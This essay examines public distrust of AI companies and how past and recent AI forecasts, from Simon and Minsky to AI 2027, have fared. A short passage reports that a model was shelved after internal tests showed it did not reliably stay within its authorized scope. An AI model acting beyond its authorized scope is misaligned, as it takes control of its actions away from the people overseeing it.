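Polls provide more evidence of how much people distrust AI companies than of why. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had not so much, and only 3% had a lot. The 74% who distrusted the leaders and the 73% who were concerned about human survival add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans both distrust the leaders and share a fear that several of them have expressed.

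Distrust may even increase the fear, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of reckless people. When the pollsters asked respondents which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI acting on its own. And 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Other polls show doubts about how the companies behave. In 2023, the Sentience Institute found that 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted an AI's creators to keep control of its current and future versions. In September 2026, 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*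 (2026) reports that Americans tend not to think the companies will manage AI responsibly on their own.

These questions cover greed, competence and care, but not whether the companies tell the truth about how soon AGI will arrive. A person could think OpenAI is careless and still believe its dates, or think its staff are careful but have misjudged the speed of progress.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists, and scientists in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where some of the researchers work, says the survey used a national probability sample, meaning that the researchers chose people at random instead of taking volunteers. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit. AI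 scientists had the worst overall rating, mainly because of one part of prudence, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

These ratings are indirect evidence about the effect of missed predictions. If failed forecasts had badly hurt AI scientists' reputation, their ratings for credibility or for correcting mistakes should have been lower. Instead, people seem more worried about the harm AI scientists' work might cause. The evidence is weak because respondents were judging AI science as a whole, and few may have had forecasts in mind. They also answered between 2023 and 2025, before several of the best-known predicted dates for AGI had arrived.

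Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology and media habits predicted people's views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science. That could change, since Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that President Trump has called the fears about AI a hoax. For now, opponents of rapid development include both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

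In a 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, Americans most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists also ranked well. One in five people trusted nobody, and that share was higher among those who had never used AI (35%) and those who were very concerned about its long-term effects (30%).

Knowing more about AI did not make people more trusting. Of the respondents who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 26% trusted no one. Those who scored badly trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits. But frequent users and self-described experts were also fairly open to letting the companies decide how to develop AI, which suggests that people don't trust the companies only because they know little about AI. Some of these users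 and experts work in the industry, which may explain part of their openness.

The question was about safety, and people might trust different sources on timelines. Forecasters outside the companies also disagree about the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project, for example, give different timelines.

### Are the forecasts and warnings marketing?

Some critics say not only that company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but that the forecasts and warnings are a form of advertising. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) made an early version of this argument, saying that talk of extinction supports the industry's story that its product is powerful and therefore valuable. The same logic applies to timelines, because a company that will have AGI in two years is worth more than one that sells a good writing assistant.

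In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. They argue that people who promise a paradise and people who warn of an apocalypse both wrongly assume that enormously powerful AI is on its way. In their view, this assumption helps companies raise money and distracts the public from the harm that existing systems do to workers, artists and others.

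The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more moderate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI could change the economy as much as electricity or the internet did, but they expect this to take decades because firms and institutions are slow to adopt even very capable technology. Their earlier book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) blames researchers and journalists, as well as companies, for the hype. On their account, a company leader can sincerely believe a forecast and still be wrong, so evidence of sincerity would weaken Bender and Hanna's case much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

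The charge also comes from inside the industry. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, saying it was too powerful to release more widely because criminals might misuse it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company notes that not long afterward OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have decided that restricting access was effective marketing. Restricting a product loses some sales but also makes it sound more impressive, so it is hard to tell whether a company is acting out of caution or for publicity.

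*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of Americans in a Politico poll said AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore overstates the findings in concluding that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because people who reject the word "stunt" may be unsure, or may think the leaders are sincere but mistaken. The answers may also reflect the news at the time, since the pollsters interviewed people on September 13–15, 2026, just after several Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone and while the warnings were getting heavy coverage.

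One reply to the charge is that the warnings are older than most of the products. According to Fast Company, OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they thought the technology was too risky to leave to the profit motive, and they had no chatbot to advertise at the time. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years. This history is good evidence that the fear was sincere at first, but weaker evidence about how a company uses that fear once it has investors and customers.

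The public's dislike of AI counts against the idea that AI leaders' warnings are marketing aimed at consumers. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57% said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Fast Company suggests that the leaders' own warnings may be partly to blame, and Axios describes the companies as panicked by the public's hostility. This is weaker evidence against the idea that the warnings are aimed at investors. The public may not be the intended audience, and a warning that frightens voters could still impress an investor, or a general who wants the most powerful system available.

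The best reply to the suspicion that AI warnings are marketing is that some people have made sacrifices when giving them. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He insisted that his post was not marketing, though Interia reports that some commentators were not convinced. A marketing plan would not normally require giving up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the field. But he also gained a lot of attention, with 142 million views on X according to Axios.

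Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Shelving a finished model is better evidence that a company is worried about it than issuing a warning is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the company is worried. If a worried company would issue a warning 90% of the time, and an unworried company that wanted attention would do so 80% of the time, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to only 53%. If a worried company would shelve the model 30% of the time, and an unworried one 5% of the time, shelving it should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

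The second figure depends heavily on how often an unworried company would also hold the model back. A company with no fear of catastrophe might do so because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and could bring lawsuits. If it would do so 15% of the time, the listener's probability should rise only to 67%. The shelved release is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety concerns aren't only for show, but it doesn't prove that the company fears extinction.

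Shelving a model is also poor evidence about timelines. A model can act outside its limits without being close to AGI, so someone can believe OpenAI about the danger and reject its dates. A company loses sales when it shelves a model, but its leader risks little at the time by naming a year for AGI. A leader who wanted to show they were as serious about a date could bet a large sum on it.

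## Which AI predictions failed before 2023, and what did the failures cost?

The most famous failed predictions come from the first fifteen years of AI research, when several of the field's founders expected machines to match people within a generation or sooner. The costliest failed prediction came in the 1980s and was about commercial software that was never meant to be as intelligent as a person. Both times, the visible reaction came mostly from those paying for the work, and there is little sign that the public lost trust.

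### What the founders predicted

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, a social scientist and AI pioneer, made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and a journal printed it as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions.

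Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. The earliest good candidate is probably the Robbins conjecture, posed in algebra in the 1930s and proved by a program in 1996. They expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs, which did not happen either. Their remaining prediction, that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", is hard to score because they did not say how many critics had to accept it.

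Simon had some reason for optimism. He, Newell and the programmer Clifford Shaw had written a program that found proofs in logic, and other computers were designing small electric motors and playing decent checkers. He warned his audience that such successes were still very few, but he expected the same methods to extend, in a "visible future", to the whole range of problems people work on. Some of the founders also believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand intelligence in general, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a man who knew chess well and laughed after reading about the program behind the chess prediction, though he was remembering this long afterward and got the year of the speech wrong.

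Simon's broadest prediction was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often cite it from his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore either 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either year.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But a person can have a comparative advantage while being worse than a machine at everything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting but only twice as productive at driving a bulldozer, and there are too few machines to do both, the person should drive the bulldozer. Simon's caveat therefore limits his prediction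 about jobs much more than his prediction about what machines could do. He was just as calm about jobs in a 1966 letter defending his book in The New York Review of Books, where he argued that automation had not on balance pushed workers out of the labor market.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that prediction had failed by 1997. He had been more careful in 1961, when he said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

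The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, another researcher who had talked to the journalist, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

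Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky's 1967 writing suggests he had been more optimistic than he remembered, though much less so than Darrach claimed.

Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good moved his forecast from sixteen years away to about twenty-four. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years.

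### The first funding cuts

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations. Popular histories usually date the first one to 1974–1980, but the American government had already canceled its generous funding for one part of AI, machine translation, in 1966. It did so after a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one.

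The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had never had much faith in AI. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was almost completely false, and Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce was unmoved and asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill argued that AI had nowhere had the major impact its researchers once promised. He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but opposed the attempt to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He described the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to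 researchers. The council published it with replies from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Missed promises were part of Lighthill's case, but they may not have caused the cut. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, says the report was meant to help the council decide on requests for support. If Haigh is right, the council had already decided on the cut, and the failed promises gave it a respectable reason.

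American AI research depended heavily on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1973, Congress prohibited the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose because of Vietnam-era concerns that the military had too much power over university research. The law would have hurt AI even if every prediction had come true. AI was especially vulnerable because it needed expensive computers, had few products to sell, and relied on a handful of well-connected laboratories. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report had much effect outside Britain.

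ARPA's support had not depended on believing the boldest predictions either. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, funded MIT generously. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) had reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, though Licklider said the number of years "may be 10 or 500".

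Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. These figures do not rule out serious cuts at the leading centers, which Haigh accepts may have suffered, because joining a group costs far less than funding a laboratory. But they show that a growing number of computing specialists wanted to follow AI after its best-known predictions had failed.

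Pollsters in those decades don't seem to have asked the public whether it trusted AI forecasts. Americans in the early 1960s worried about automation, but the examples in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* concern machines already in factories. In 1963, when unemployment was stubbornly high, Life pictured a machine tool surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Someone afraid of losing a job to that machine had no particular reason to care that a computer had not become chess champion by the date Simon predicted.

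### The collapse of expert systems

By the early 1980s, companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into instructions for the factory. It started with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

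In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the American government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain and Europe started large programs of their own. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

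At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case in which, within five years, the military program collapsed, the Fifth Generation project went nowhere, the startups failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some of his colleagues called this possibility the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

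Most of what McDermott warned about happened, which makes his warning one of the most accurate forecasts in the history of AI. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in the early 1990s after it had produced experimental parallel computers but nothing that could hold an ordinary conversation. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. Researchers also renamed their projects, as McDermott had predicted, and some of the work that led to today's AI continued as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition".

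This collapse was the most expensive disappointment before 2023, but it had little to do with AGI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three predictions of high-level machine intelligence published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power. Many researchers had learned from the 1960s to avoid naming dates. The collapse is therefore better evidence of how customers react to a disappointing product than of how people react when AGI fails to arrive.

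The AI downturn of the late 1980s had causes besides missed predictions. Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. DEC had 59 technical employees doing this by 1989, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. A customer who dropped the software because of these costs might have trusted AI researchers as much as before. DARPA reduced its AI funding partly because of the Reagan administration's budget cuts and partly because the agency's leaders had become more interested in high-performance numerical computing. South Korea, where the AI boom had been smaller, increased its funding for AI in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

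Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases. Both began as bold academic ideas of doubtful practicality, and startups brought both to market at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because nearly every large company came to need their products. Early hype did databases no lasting harm, so hype alone probably did not ruin expert systems.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

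One of the more familiar failed predictions from the 2010s came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but said hospitals should stop training radiologists at once. By 2021, AI matched specialists at some narrow tasks in reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures, and many hospitals could not find enough of them. In 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

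Elon Musk has missed more dates, and his predictions were more exact. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla missed both dates. It began carrying passengers in a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to monitor it.

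There is little clear evidence that these misses reduced trust in Hinton or Musk. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and journalists still ask for his forecasts. Some buyers of Tesla's driver-assistance software sued the company over its promises, which suggests that missed dates matter more to people who paid for the promised product. Many investors stayed with Musk, while much of the public turned against him for reasons that include his politics. Neither case shows what would have happened if the predictions had been more modest.

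Hinton's prediction could still have done harm if people had believed it. A medical school that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have made the shortage worse and could not have corrected the mistake quickly, because training a specialist takes years.

### What the systematic reviews found

A list of famous mistakes cannot show how often AI forecasts fail. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Armstrong could turn 95 of them into a single date for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

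Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and late enough to protect the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 forecasters' dates fell within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

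The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' timelines look like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Some forecasters, including Good, were therefore counted as experts for one prediction and as non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

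| Who made the prediction | Share expecting AI in 10–25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers resemble futurists here, other AI researchers are more cautious, and people outside these groups are more cautious still. The samples are very small, so the exact percentages mean little. The new figures also don't show that the experts were right. Armstrong and Sotala have a separate argument for doubting the experts, which the mistake doesn't affect. People become good at judging things through repeated practice and quick feedback, which people who predict AGI don't get.

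The paper also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest and similarly clustered around twenty years. This is weaker evidence against recent forecasts than it seems, because the failures were bound to be mostly old predictions or very short ones. A prediction made in 2005, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than seven years. A correct forecast made twenty years before AGI arrived would also fall in the same cluster.

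Most of the predictions had not failed when Armstrong and Sotala counted them. The median predicted date in their data was 2030. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of that data, the median is 2033 or 2037, depending on how one reads statements such as "AI will exist before 3000". About half of the forecasts are therefore still open in 2026.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the edited version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (only five forecasts), a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

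### The predictions people forget

Five or six people are a poor sample of a whole field, and a 1972 survey suggests that their colleagues were more cautious. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. AI Impacts, which counts 63 respondents in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, considers the survey substantial evidence that researchers were less optimistic than the early public statements suggest.

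The survey supports Muehlhauser's view that the famous quotations exaggerate the early hype, but it does not make the field look well calibrated. On most definitions of human-level AI, the 59% of respondents who expected it within fifty years of 1972, or by 2022, were wrong. They included many who would have seemed cautious next to Simon. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence, so some may have thought another answer about equally likely.

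Researchers who expected slow progress probably also had less reason to publish a date. Most early AI papers contain no timeline. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the field's first major workshop in 1956, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's at the time. But Shannon's forecast had no deadline that journalists could look up, whereas Simon's chess prediction did.

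Quotable predictions attract more study. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases in detail and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. They may be right, but it is risky to generalize from predictions that became famous partly because they were so confident. A random sample would not easily solve this problem, because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely include a probability, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

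People also tend to forget skeptics' mistakes. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate between languages because translation requires intuition. Millions of people now use machine translation. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975* made the more careful prediction that management would not be automated "by 1975 or ever" if that meant doing without human judgment. This was true as of 1975, but nobody can confirm the "or ever". Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI was largely right about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote as if no digital computer could ever do what those methods could not.

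Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey and judged that AI had improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

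Excessive pessimism can also do harm. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical proofs of what simple neural networks could not do. The proofs were correct, but many people wrongly took them to show that the whole approach would fail. Funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing, and a leading 1983 AI textbook mentioned learning from a random network only to say that it had never worked. Larger versions of these networks now run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Minsky's skepticism about neural networks may have delayed AI more than the excessive optimism he is remembered for.

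## How have predictions made since 2023 turned out?

Many predictions made since 2023 have already passed their deadlines, because forecasters often allowed only a year or two, compared with the decades Simon and Minsky allowed. Those who said AI would surpass human abilities in general by the end of 2025 were wrong. On narrower questions, such as when AI would write simple programs, researchers and professional forecasters were more often too cautious.

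### Too early

In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts about that year, calls this mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. For example, a chatbot in late 2025 could beat most mathematicians at some competition problems but still fail at a task that an office assistant would find easy. Musk made a similar prediction at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest.

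Two less famous forecasts for 2025 also failed. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward each. This was a mild error, because four in ten forecasts made at 60% should fail. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. That definition was clear, but much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI.

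Dario Amodei's best-known prediction is harder to score. In March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025, just after the first deadline, he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then added that this was true of many teams but not all.

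Anthropic's own figures suggest that his prediction was too early even for his own company. *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. The exact share could have been 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so. Google has reported 75% for its new code, and many other companies use AI less.

Amodei's forecast was still more accurate than assuming that little would change. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. Someone who had expected the share to reach 20% by May 2026 would have missed by far more than Amodei did, but the press would not have covered the error. The share of code written by AI also tends to overstate progress toward AGI, since an engineer can let AI write every line and still decide what the program should do.

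### Too late

Unlike forecasters with a product launch to promote, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues tended to expect progress later than it came. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it and definitely could by 2024.

Their estimates for high-level machine intelligence changed just as abruptly. Grace and colleagues found that the year by which researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and it evidently surprised researchers as much as it surprised other people.

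Some of the 2023 forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet but already look too cautious. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. AI can't do the whole job yet, but if METR is right that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, AI is already doing much of the job seven years before 2033.

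Researchers weren't always too cautious, though. Respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, so they apparently thought many of the 2016 dates had been too early. The definition of success also makes excessive caution easier to detect than excessive optimism. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, should it choose to. One working program proves that a task is feasible, but if none exists, the laboratories may not have tried.

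Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also become outdated quickly. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of the year, and Mythos had nearly reached that level before the survey closed. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. On one benchmark, the expert forecast for 2026 was 14% and AI reached 33%. The forecast and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

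In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The AGI companies' revenue, however, was about twice what respondents expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Individuals may have more reason to, since people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect rapid progress on them and still have a late timeline.

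Some individual forecasters have also been too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January predictions for the year. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could do already looked too low. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal later seemed to have failed too, but the author looked closely and found the case ambiguous.

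The skeptic at Redwood Research who gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only a 6% chance may have underestimated near-term progress. The skeptic expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. METR's 1.7-fold speedup is for overall progress, which also depends on computing power and good ideas, so engineering alone probably sped up more. The skeptic could still be right that Anthropic's prediction will clearly have failed by mid-2027.

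### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good recent example of how hard it is to score forecasts. In its scenario, an AI company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and said that their goal was "predictive accuracy". It contains many specific predictions, which they have since graded in public.

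Readers had some reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, because his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*, turned out to be unusually accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, lists some of its mistakes. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not occur.

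The authors did say that 2027 was uncertain. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the first footnote on the scenario's front page, where they wrote that their median dates were somewhat later than the story's. Alexander subtitled his post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

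Few readers would guess from the title AI 2027 and the words "best guess" that Kokotajlo's median forecast was already later than 2027 when the scenario was published. Lifland told AXRP that the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that added detail makes a story less likely to be true. This is a good defense of the details but a weaker defense of the title, and Lifland has acknowledged that the team should have made its uncertainty clearer.

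### How the authors' dates moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says these dates then moved earlier by about a year and a half, which gives the approximate figures in the last row.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
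|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland made the largest revision in the table, moving his forecast from 2060 to 2031 in four years. He did so partly because AI did much better on two academic benchmarks than he and other forecasters had expected. Newspapers gave far more attention to the authors' subsequent revisions, which moved their forecasts two to four years later. Kokotajlo's median in 2026 is close to where it was in 2021.

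In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their predictions to later dates for several reasons. Lifland corrected errors in the group's model. METR also ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI, so AI was probably helping less than *AI 2027* had assumed. A median can also move later simply because time passes without AGI, which doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster made a mistake.

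The authors moved their dates earlier in April 2026, based partly on measurement and partly on judgment. METR's newer data suggested that the length of task AI could do was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought that fully automated programming would require AI to do tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. This was a judgment, and someone less impressed could reasonably have kept the old figure. In August, after adding two new forecasting methods, the authors moved their dates slightly earlier again.

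### How the authors graded themselves

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. The group averaged across categories because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A simple mean of all 15 would have given 75%.

The story's least accurate prediction was for SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story also predicted that the leading AI company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the story's authors put the actual lead at two months at most.

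How progress on METR's measure of coding ability compares with the forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model in which AI surpassed human programmers in March 2027. It was only 66% as fast as on a graph they had shared publicly, which contained an error that titotal had criticized. The corrected version is a fair standard for judging the model, but the graph is better for judging what the forecasters told the public, because people saw the graph.

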